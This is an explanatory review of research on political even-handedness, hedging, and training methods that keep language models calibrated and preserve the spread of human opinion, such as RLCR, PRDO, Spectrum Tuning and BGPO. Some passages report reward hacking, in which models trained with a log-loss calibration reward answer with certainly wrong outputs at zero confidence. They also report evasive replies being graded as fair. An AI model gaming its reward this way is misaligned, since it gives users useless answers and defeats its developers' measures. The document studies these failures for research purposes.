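The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply seemed helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An even-handedness score therefore depends partly on whether the grader rates an evasive answer as fair.

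Even-handedness tests can detect faults that calibration tests miss. A model might correctly report that the public splits 50/30/20 on clock policy, then write a thorough essay for standard time and a weak one for changing the clocks. It would pass a calibration test but give worse help to people who prefer changing the clocks.

Conversely, a model that told everyone the public was evenly split would treat the three camps equally but be wrong about their size. Equal treatment doesn't depend on how many people hold a view. Someone preparing for a debate may need an equally good essay for a position with 5% support, but a reader who wants to know what the public thinks needs to be told that 5% support it.

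### Uninformative hedges and false balance

A hedge is informative if it appears more often on false claims than on true ones. Suppose half of a model's claims are true. If the model hedges 80% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones, a hedged claim has a 20% chance of being true and an unhedged claim has an 80% chance. If it hedges 80% of both, hedged and unhedged claims each have a 50% chance of being true.

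Horn (2026) complains in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* that recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly add small caveats that seem to have little to do with whether a claim is true. This is one user's impression, but researchers could test it by removing the hedges from a set of answers, giving the original and edited versions to different readers, and comparing the readers' forecasts. If both groups' forecasts were equally good, the hedges weren't helping.

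Hedging does more harm on settled questions. If "people disagree" leads a reader to forecast an even three-way split, the forecast's Brier loss is 0.047 above the best possible on the clock question. On a question that people split 95/4/1, the excess is 0.571, about 12 times as large.

Readers can also mistake disagreement among people for doubt about the facts. It is true that some Americans believe the Earth is flat, but presenting that belief as a serious rival to the evidence would be false balance. Researchers can check for this mistake by asking readers what share of people hold the belief and how likely it is to be true. An answer that reports the roughly 10% found in the 2022 survey and states that the Earth is round should help readers answer both questions correctly.

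Policy questions often involve both evidence and people's priorities. A model that treated every part of the clock debate as evenly balanced could make good evidence look like a matter of taste, while one that called questions settled too quickly would hide real disagreement. Anthropic's rule depends on whether a consensus exists, so Claude has to judge that first.

### Why neutral answers don't show a spread

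Two models could write the same neutral paragraph about the clocks even if, when each answers as 1,000 different Americans, one model's answers split 50/30/20 and the other's split 90/7/3.

Post-training can produce neutral wording directly. Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit certain traits, including that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. A model could learn to write this way about every political issue without learning how people divide on those issues. Conversely, a model that argues for standard time because a user asked it to may still be uncertain about the issue.

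Researchers can learn more by comparing a model's wording across many questions, because wording that changes with the split in public opinion gives readers some information about that split. If the model writes "people disagree" whether the public splits 50/50 or 95/5, readers can't tell the two kinds of question apart, and their forecasts will have no resolution.

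## Training methods that preserve the spread

Training a model to maximise average reward favours a single answer, because average reward is linear in the model's probabilities. Several research teams have therefore added a proper scoring rule to training. Their methods score different probabilities, and a method that corrects a model's confidence in its answers can leave its spread of opinion as narrow as before.

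### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer with 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64.

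Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The squared term is a Brier loss, so the model does best by stating q = p. Its expected reward is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is right, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Without the correctness term, the Brier loss alone would give an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is as high for a certainly wrong answer as for a certainly right one. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with the Brier loss alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

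Log loss is also strictly proper, but it doesn't work as safely here. With log loss in place of the squared term, an honest model's expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0, then negative until p reaches about 65%. A model whose best answer is less likely than this threshold to be right can earn more by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. That answer is useless, even though the model's confidence in it is perfectly calibrated.

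Damani and colleagues showed this in a toy task. Each problem had five options with unknown probabilities. The model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one, but it could also give the invalid answer −1. With the Brier version, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. With the log version, it gave −1 with zero confidence almost every time, for an accuracy of 0% and an ECE of 0. The formulas predict this collapse. If every guess had a 34.4% chance of being right and the model stated that confidence, guessing would earn an average reward of about 0.12 under the Brier version and −0.30 under the log version, while answering −1 with zero confidence would earn 0 under both.

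The log version didn't collapse on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy there was 59.5%, only slightly below the Brier version's 62.1%, so a bad incentive doesn't always lead to collapse during training.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards have this loophole. The Brier version is safe only if the weight k on the squared term is at most 1. The expected reward is p − kp(1 − p), which falls at first as p rises from 0 if k is above 1. They also found that models exploited unsafe rewards on some questions in realistic datasets. One of their safe alternatives gives a reward of q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A wrong answer with 99% confidence receives −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR, so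 this reward might suit developers who mainly want to prevent confident errors.

The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each method on HotpotQA-style questions and also tested both resulting models on six other datasets.

| Version | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
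| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on the training task and did not lower it elsewhere. Its calibration carried over only partly to new datasets, where an ECE of 0.21 is still poor. A more serious problem was that accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8% in a variant trained on mathematics after a short round of SFT. This was largely because the model had learned to write a number as its final answer even when its reasoning had reached the right word. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

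RLCR trains the confidence a model states in its answers, and it could even narrow the spread of opinions. Suppose a developer used it on the clock question and counted an answer as correct if it matched a randomly chosen American's. Answering "standard time" with 50% confidence would earn an average reward of 0.25, while answering "daylight saving time" with 30% confidence would earn 0.09. The model would learn to always answer "standard time" with 50% confidence. That confidence would match the share of Americans who prefer standard time, but if the model simulated 1,000 respondents, all of them would choose standard time.

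### Scoring every option

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the score to the model's whole distribution over the options. In its method, post-rationale distribution optimization (PRDO), the model writes some reasoning and then assigns probabilities to the option letters, and training adjusts the model to lower the Brier loss of those probabilities. The reasoning gets no reward, and a penalty keeps it close to the original model's. If the outcomes were survey respondents' answers to the clock question, the best distribution would be 50/30/20.

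PRDO scores the distribution from each reasoning attempt separately. If it averaged the distributions first, a model could score well by reaching near certainty in favor of standard time on half of its attempts and daylight saving time on the other half. Gao and colleagues compared the two options on ChaosNLI, which has 100 annotators per item. Scoring each attempt separately brought both the distribution from a single attempt and the average over 16 attempts closer to the annotators' split.

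That was the paper's only test on human disagreement. The main tests used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten options per question. After reinforcement learning with GRPO and a reward for correct answers, small models gave at least 99% confidence to more than 60% of their wrong answers. With PRDO, that share was about 1% or less, and accuracy was 2.6 to 4.1 points higher than with GRPO.

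PRDO uses a different score from GRPO, and it adjusts the option probabilities directly instead of rewarding sampled answers. To test which difference mattered, Gao and colleagues kept the direct adjustment but replaced the Brier loss with the linear score. The models became overconfident again, which suggests that the proper score had prevented the overconfidence.

The gains didn't extend to every task. When the smallest model judged whether proposed solutions to math problems were right, PRDO ranked its doubtful answers better than GRPO did but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The better ranking held on two tasks the models had not been trained on.

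### Fine-tuning on people's answers

SFT already uses a proper score, log loss, so a developer can restore some spread by fine-tuning on survey results. Jo (2026) did this with a post-trained one-billion-parameter Llama model in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. On OpinionQA, the model's average Wasserstein distance from the Pew results was 0.22 before fine-tuning. Choosing the single best temperature reduced it to 0.17, and fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on questions left out of training.

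Fine-tuning on one topic also helped on almost all of the others. It helped most when the topics were related, such as politics and trust in institutions. But the model did worse on nearly all of the 15 MMLU subjects shown. Jo suspects that training on the letters A, B and C for opinion questions made the model less decisive when choosing between the same letters on factual questions. The drop might be smaller for larger models.

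Spectrum Tuning, the method Sorensen and colleagues propose, uses a much wider range of data. Its training tasks come from their Spectrum Suite collection and include individuals' survey answers, ratings, poems in a given form and draws from random number generators. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a task and write out its description, such as "answers from one respondent to a survey on daily life".
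2. Add examples from that task in random order. Each has an output and sometimes an input, such as a survey question and the person's answer to it.
3. Leave out the description 20% of the time.
4. Compute log loss on the outputs only. If there is no description, skip the first output too, because the model has no way of knowing what the task is.
5. Update the model, and go through the data only once.

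When the model predicts the first output, it has only the description and any input, so log loss is lowest if its probabilities match the distribution of the outputs. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to infer what the person or random process producing them is like. A single pass through the data matters because a model that saw the same answers many times could memorise them and become overconfident.

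Sorensen and colleagues tuned base models from three families and tested them on seven datasets from sources not used in training. The tuned models' answers were closer to the target distribution than the base models' in 10 of 21 comparisons, no different in 10, and further away in 1. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077 for Gemma and from 0.108 to 0.091 for Llama, while Qwen's hardly changed. The tuned models also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, far more than the base models did.

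The average divergence over all models and datasets was 0.083 for base models, 0.228 for ordinary post-trained models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Spectrum Tuning also reached 0.069 when it started from the post-trained models instead of the base models. This suggests that developers can reverse much of the damage from ordinary post-training, at least on questions with listed options.

The data mattered more than the format. Sorensen and colleagues used the same format with two sets of 3,900 sequences. The divergence was 0.086 with sequences from their own collection and 0.111, worse than the base models', with sequences from tasks that test knowledge and ability. This supports the idea that SFT narrows a model's distribution because its examples are narrow.

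Models trained with Spectrum Tuning did about as well as base models on general benchmarks, and worse than ordinary post-trained models. They also often ignored precise requirements such as "in five words". A survey researcher might accept these weaknesses in a separate model used for simulations, but the method would be a poor choice for a chatbot.

### Why one score for a group teaches GRPO nothing

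Reinforcement learning has trouble preserving spread because it rewards each answer separately. If answers should follow a 50/30/20 split, a single reply of "standard time" is neither right nor wrong. The developer has to look at many replies to see whether standard time comes up too often.

GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, so a developer could measure the total variation distance between the group's answers and the survey. But giving every answer in the group the same reward based on that distance wouldn't change the model. GRPO learns from each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, so if all the rewards are equal, every advantage is 0.

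Arabi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by splitting 256 answers into four subgroups and comparing the subgroups' scores. The error was the same after training as before. An answer in a good subgroup gets credit even if the model already gives it too often, so the signal is very noisy. The signal also includes the distance produced by chance, which even a perfect model can't avoid.

Their solution, the witness advantage, gives each answer its own reward. It starts from the squared distance between the model's distribution π and the target q:

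D = Σ (π(x) − q(x))²

If π(x) rises slightly, D changes at a rate of 2(π(x) − q(x)). This rate is positive for answers the model gives too often and negative for those it gives too rarely. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers with high rewards, so a reward of 2(q(x) − π(x)) makes the average training step move in the direction that reduces D fastest.

The developer doesn't know π(x) exactly, but the group provides an estimate. The witness advantage of answer i is

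A_i = 2(q(x_i) − p̂_−i(x_i))

where p̂_−i(x_i) is the share of the other answers in the group that match answer i. Arabi and colleagues leave answer i out because it always matches itself, and counting it would slightly favour common answers. GRPO then subtracts the group average as usual, which introduces a small error. With 64 answers in a group, it shifts the final distribution by at most 0.016 in total variation.

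Suppose the model answers the clock question ten times, choosing standard time nine times and daylight saving time once. Each standard time answer matches 8 of the other 9, so its witness advantage is 2(0.5 − 0.89), or −0.78. The daylight saving answer matches none, so its advantage is 2(0.3 − 0), or 0.6. GRPO then subtracts the average, −0.64, which changes the advantages to −0.14 and 1.24, and training makes daylight saving time more likely.

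Switching doesn't appear among the answers in this group, so it gets no direct credit. An answer has to appear before a reward can reinforce it, and an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 6% of groups of 64. The method may therefore be slow to bring back a view that earlier training has almost eliminated.

The size of the reward also matters for rare answers. Arabi and colleagues tested a version that used only the reward's sign, which shows whether an answer was too common or too rare but not by how much. This version worked about as well on most targets but failed on targets with many rare outcomes. With groups of 64, it would keep raising the probability of an answer with a target of 0.1% until it reached about 1.1%.

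Training a small Qwen model on artificial distributions, such as biased coins, reduced its excess total variation by 36% on types of distribution it hadn't seen. The table compares this with SFT on the same targets.

| Version | Excess total variation, unseen types | MMLU | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| SFT on the exact distributions | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
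| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

SFT did better on new settings of the types seen in training, but it badly damaged the model's general abilities. The witness advantage left those abilities almost unchanged.

A second experiment used GlobalOpinionQA and coloured balls drawn from an urn. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess on new questions of both kinds and 61% to 72% on an unseen task about book preferences. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.1 points.

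In most of these tests, the prompt stated the target distribution, so the model mainly learned to sample from percentages it was given. Arabi and colleagues also removed the percentages from the test prompts, leaving clues such as the respondent's country. Training still cut the excess by 56% to 69%. This is better evidence that the method could help with real opinions, but it comes from a single model with 1.5 billion parameters.

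### Rewards for simulated respondents

*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward but doesn't state the target in the prompt. The model reads a description of a survey respondent and answers a question as that person. The training program then picks one of the groups the person belongs to, such as Republicans. The reward is the difference between how often people in that group gave this answer and how often the model has recently given it when answering as members of the group, plus 1 if the model's answer matches the respondent's. For ordered options, the comparison uses running totals.

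They trained Qwen3-4B on OpinionQA. These are the results on questions it hadn't seen:

| Training | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Group differences (correlation with people's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Exact-match reward only | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Exact match plus group reward | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |
| SFT on the answer shares | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |

The group reward lowered the divergence by 14.6% compared with the exact-match reward alone, with almost no loss of accuracy. The reduction was 34.5% on questions from the training set asked about new respondents, so much of the benefit didn't carry over to new questions.

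SFT had by far the lowest divergence, but its answers barely reflected how people's answers differ between groups. It had mostly learned the overall share of people who chose each answer, regardless of group. Its accuracy looks worse partly because exact-match accuracy on sampled answers favours narrow distributions. That can't be the only reason, because a baseline that used each question's true overall shares for everyone scored 51.3%.

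The exact-match term may be holding the combined reward back. Suppose the clock question has unordered options and the descriptions reveal nothing about people's views. With equal weights, training settles where every answer earns the same expected reward, which for k options is at

π_i = 2q_i − 1/k

if none of these is negative. For a 50/30/20 split, the result is about 67/27/7. The model would still exaggerate the majority, though much less than with an exact-match reward alone. Giving more weight to the group term would bring it closer to the true shares, and Ma and colleagues list varying the weights as future work.

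### Inferring the beliefs behind the answers

Li and colleagues designed belief-grouped policy optimization (BGPO) to recover information lost in pooled shares. The model first lists up to four beliefs that people might hold about a question. For each, it gives a short description, the share of people who hold it, and the groups they tend to come from. It then predicts how holders of each belief would answer. Its forecast for the whole population is the average of these predictions, weighted by the shares.

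Nobody knows which belief a real respondent holds, so BGPO uses Bayes' rule to divide the credit for each answer. Suppose the model lists two beliefs about the clocks, each held by half the public. People who care most about light mornings split 80/5/15 between standard time, daylight saving time and switching, and people who care most about light evenings split 20/55/25. Together they give 50/30/20. If a respondent chooses standard time, the probability that this person holds the first belief is

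(0.5 × 0.80) / 0.50 = 80%

The first belief's prediction therefore gets 80% of the credit for this answer and the second gets 20%. If the data include the respondent's political party, the credit also depends on how common each belief is in that party. The reward for each prediction is its log score on the answers credited to it, and the reward for each list is mainly its log score on all the answers. A small penalty for each belief discourages long lists.

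A model that seldom produces a minority belief would have few chances to learn about it. During training, BGPO therefore also has the model write some lists after being shown four people's answers, then scores those lists against four other people's answers. In a test with artificial raters, 10% of whom followed the rarest rule, leaving out this step raised the divergence for that group from 0.018 to 0.116.

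Li and colleagues compared BGPO with other methods using the same starting model, number of training steps and number of human answers per step, so their results are the best-controlled test of how the training objective affects spread. The table gives Qwen3.5-4B's Jensen–Shannon divergence from the population's answers on unseen questions.

| Training | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
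| None | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| GRPO with an exact-match reward | 0.182 | 0.225 | 0.129 |
| SFT on the answer shares | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| PRDO (log score) | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.028 |
| BGPO | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.010 |

Training with a linear reward, an exact match with one person's answer, tripled the divergence on OpinionQA. SFT and PRDO both use log scores, and each reduced the divergence by about 40%. SFT is supervised learning and PRDO is a form of reinforcement learning, so the reward seems to matter more than whether training is reinforcement learning. A model half the size showed the same pattern on all three datasets.

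Exact-match training did much less harm in the experiment by Ma and colleagues and slightly reduced the divergence. Their prompts described each respondent, so the model could give different people different answers. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the model saw only the question, and the reward favoured the most popular answer.

It is harder to say why BGPO did best. Log scores are already optimized by predicting the true population shares, so BGPO's lead over SFT in this table can't come from a better target. Thinking through why people might give different answers could help a model predict answers to new questions. But BGPO also generated about 13,600 tokens per question at each step, compared with about 4,100 for the reinforcement learning baselines, and it used respondents' group labels. The labels alone don't explain the lead, since SFT did no better on OpinionQA with party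 labels than without them. A baseline with the same amount of computation would be a useful check.

BGPO's lists can also describe beliefs that nobody seems to hold. For a painting of a ruined city, the model assigned 37% of viewers a belief that favours sadness, an emotion none of the annotators chose. Each painting has few annotators, so viewers who would choose sadness may have been missing by chance. Even so, a plausible explanation for a disagreement doesn't show that the disagreement exists.

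The main comparisons measure how well the models predict people, using the stated distributions from BGPO-trained models. They don't test the models' general abilities or the answers BGPO-trained models would give to users.

### Cheaper repairs

GX-Chen and colleagues, who argued that the usual objective is designed to collapse, propose a small change to the reward, called mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It applies to answers whose reward is above a chosen threshold. Among these, it picks the one the reference model finds most likely, z, and gives every other good answer i the reward

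r′_i = r_z + β ln(π_ref,z / π_ref,i)

Answers that are rarer in the reference model get a larger bonus. In the formula for the optimal distribution, this bonus exactly cancels the differences in the reference model's probabilities, so all the good answers become equally likely.

MARA therefore spreads probability evenly among good answers. This suits a request for story ideas, but on the clock question it would turn a correct 50/30/20 split into 33/33/33. A developer with survey results could instead use β ln(q_i / π_ref,i) as the reward, which would make the survey shares q the optimum. Both formulas describe the optimum for a question in training, so neither guarantees anything about new questions or general ability.

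Developers can also leave the model as it is and correct its probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling does this, but it normally requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by choosing the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's, which are usually better calibrated. The method, called disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), uses only questions on which the two models have the same top answer.

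Questions on which the base and post-trained models disagree would distort the temperature. Suppose the post-trained model chooses A from four options, while the base model gives A only 20%. Changing the temperature can't make A less likely than the other options, so its probability can't fall below 25%. The closest match is a uniform distribution, which requires an infinite temperature. A few such questions could make the model underconfident on all the other questions.

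DACA reduced the ECE of the post-trained Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, compared with 9.75% for temperature scaling with known answers. Luo and colleagues fitted the temperature for each subject on separate questions, so the gain holds for new questions on the same subject. Accuracy stays the same because temperature never changes the top answer. The base model can come from another developer; for example, matching GPT-4o to the base version of Gemma reduced GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0%.

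DACA improves the calibration of answer confidence. It could be tried on opinion questions too, but the corrected model would inherit the base model's spread, including any that comes from a tendency to choose certain answer letters. Leaving out questions where the base and post-trained models have different top answers might also remove many of the most divided questions, where a small change in probability is enough to change the top answer.

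Model merging changes the model itself without any training. In its simplest form, each parameter θ of the new model is a weighted average of the two versions:

θ = (1 − λ) θ_base + λ θ_post

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mainly used a variant that moves along an arc instead of a straight line, but other variants gave similar results. For Llama 3.1 8B, a mix with λ at 0.7 answered 33.0% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the post-trained model. The mix had an ECE of 0.065, compared with 0.320 for the post-trained model. The best λ varied, but 0.5 was a reasonable default.

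Merging also seems to help with opinion spread. On *SimBench*, the best merged model scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the post-trained model and 7.7 for the base model. The gain over the post-trained model is small, and choosing the best of several mixes will have exaggerated it somewhat. But *SimBench* covers many kinds of human answers that were not used to create the mix, so the result is some evidence that merging works on new questions.

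The main drawback is that merged models followed instructions less well as the share of the base model increased. Toxic output also increased, so Hu and colleagues recommend thorough safety testing before anyone uses a merged model. Merging also requires the parameters of both versions, so outsiders can't use it on the leading commercial models.
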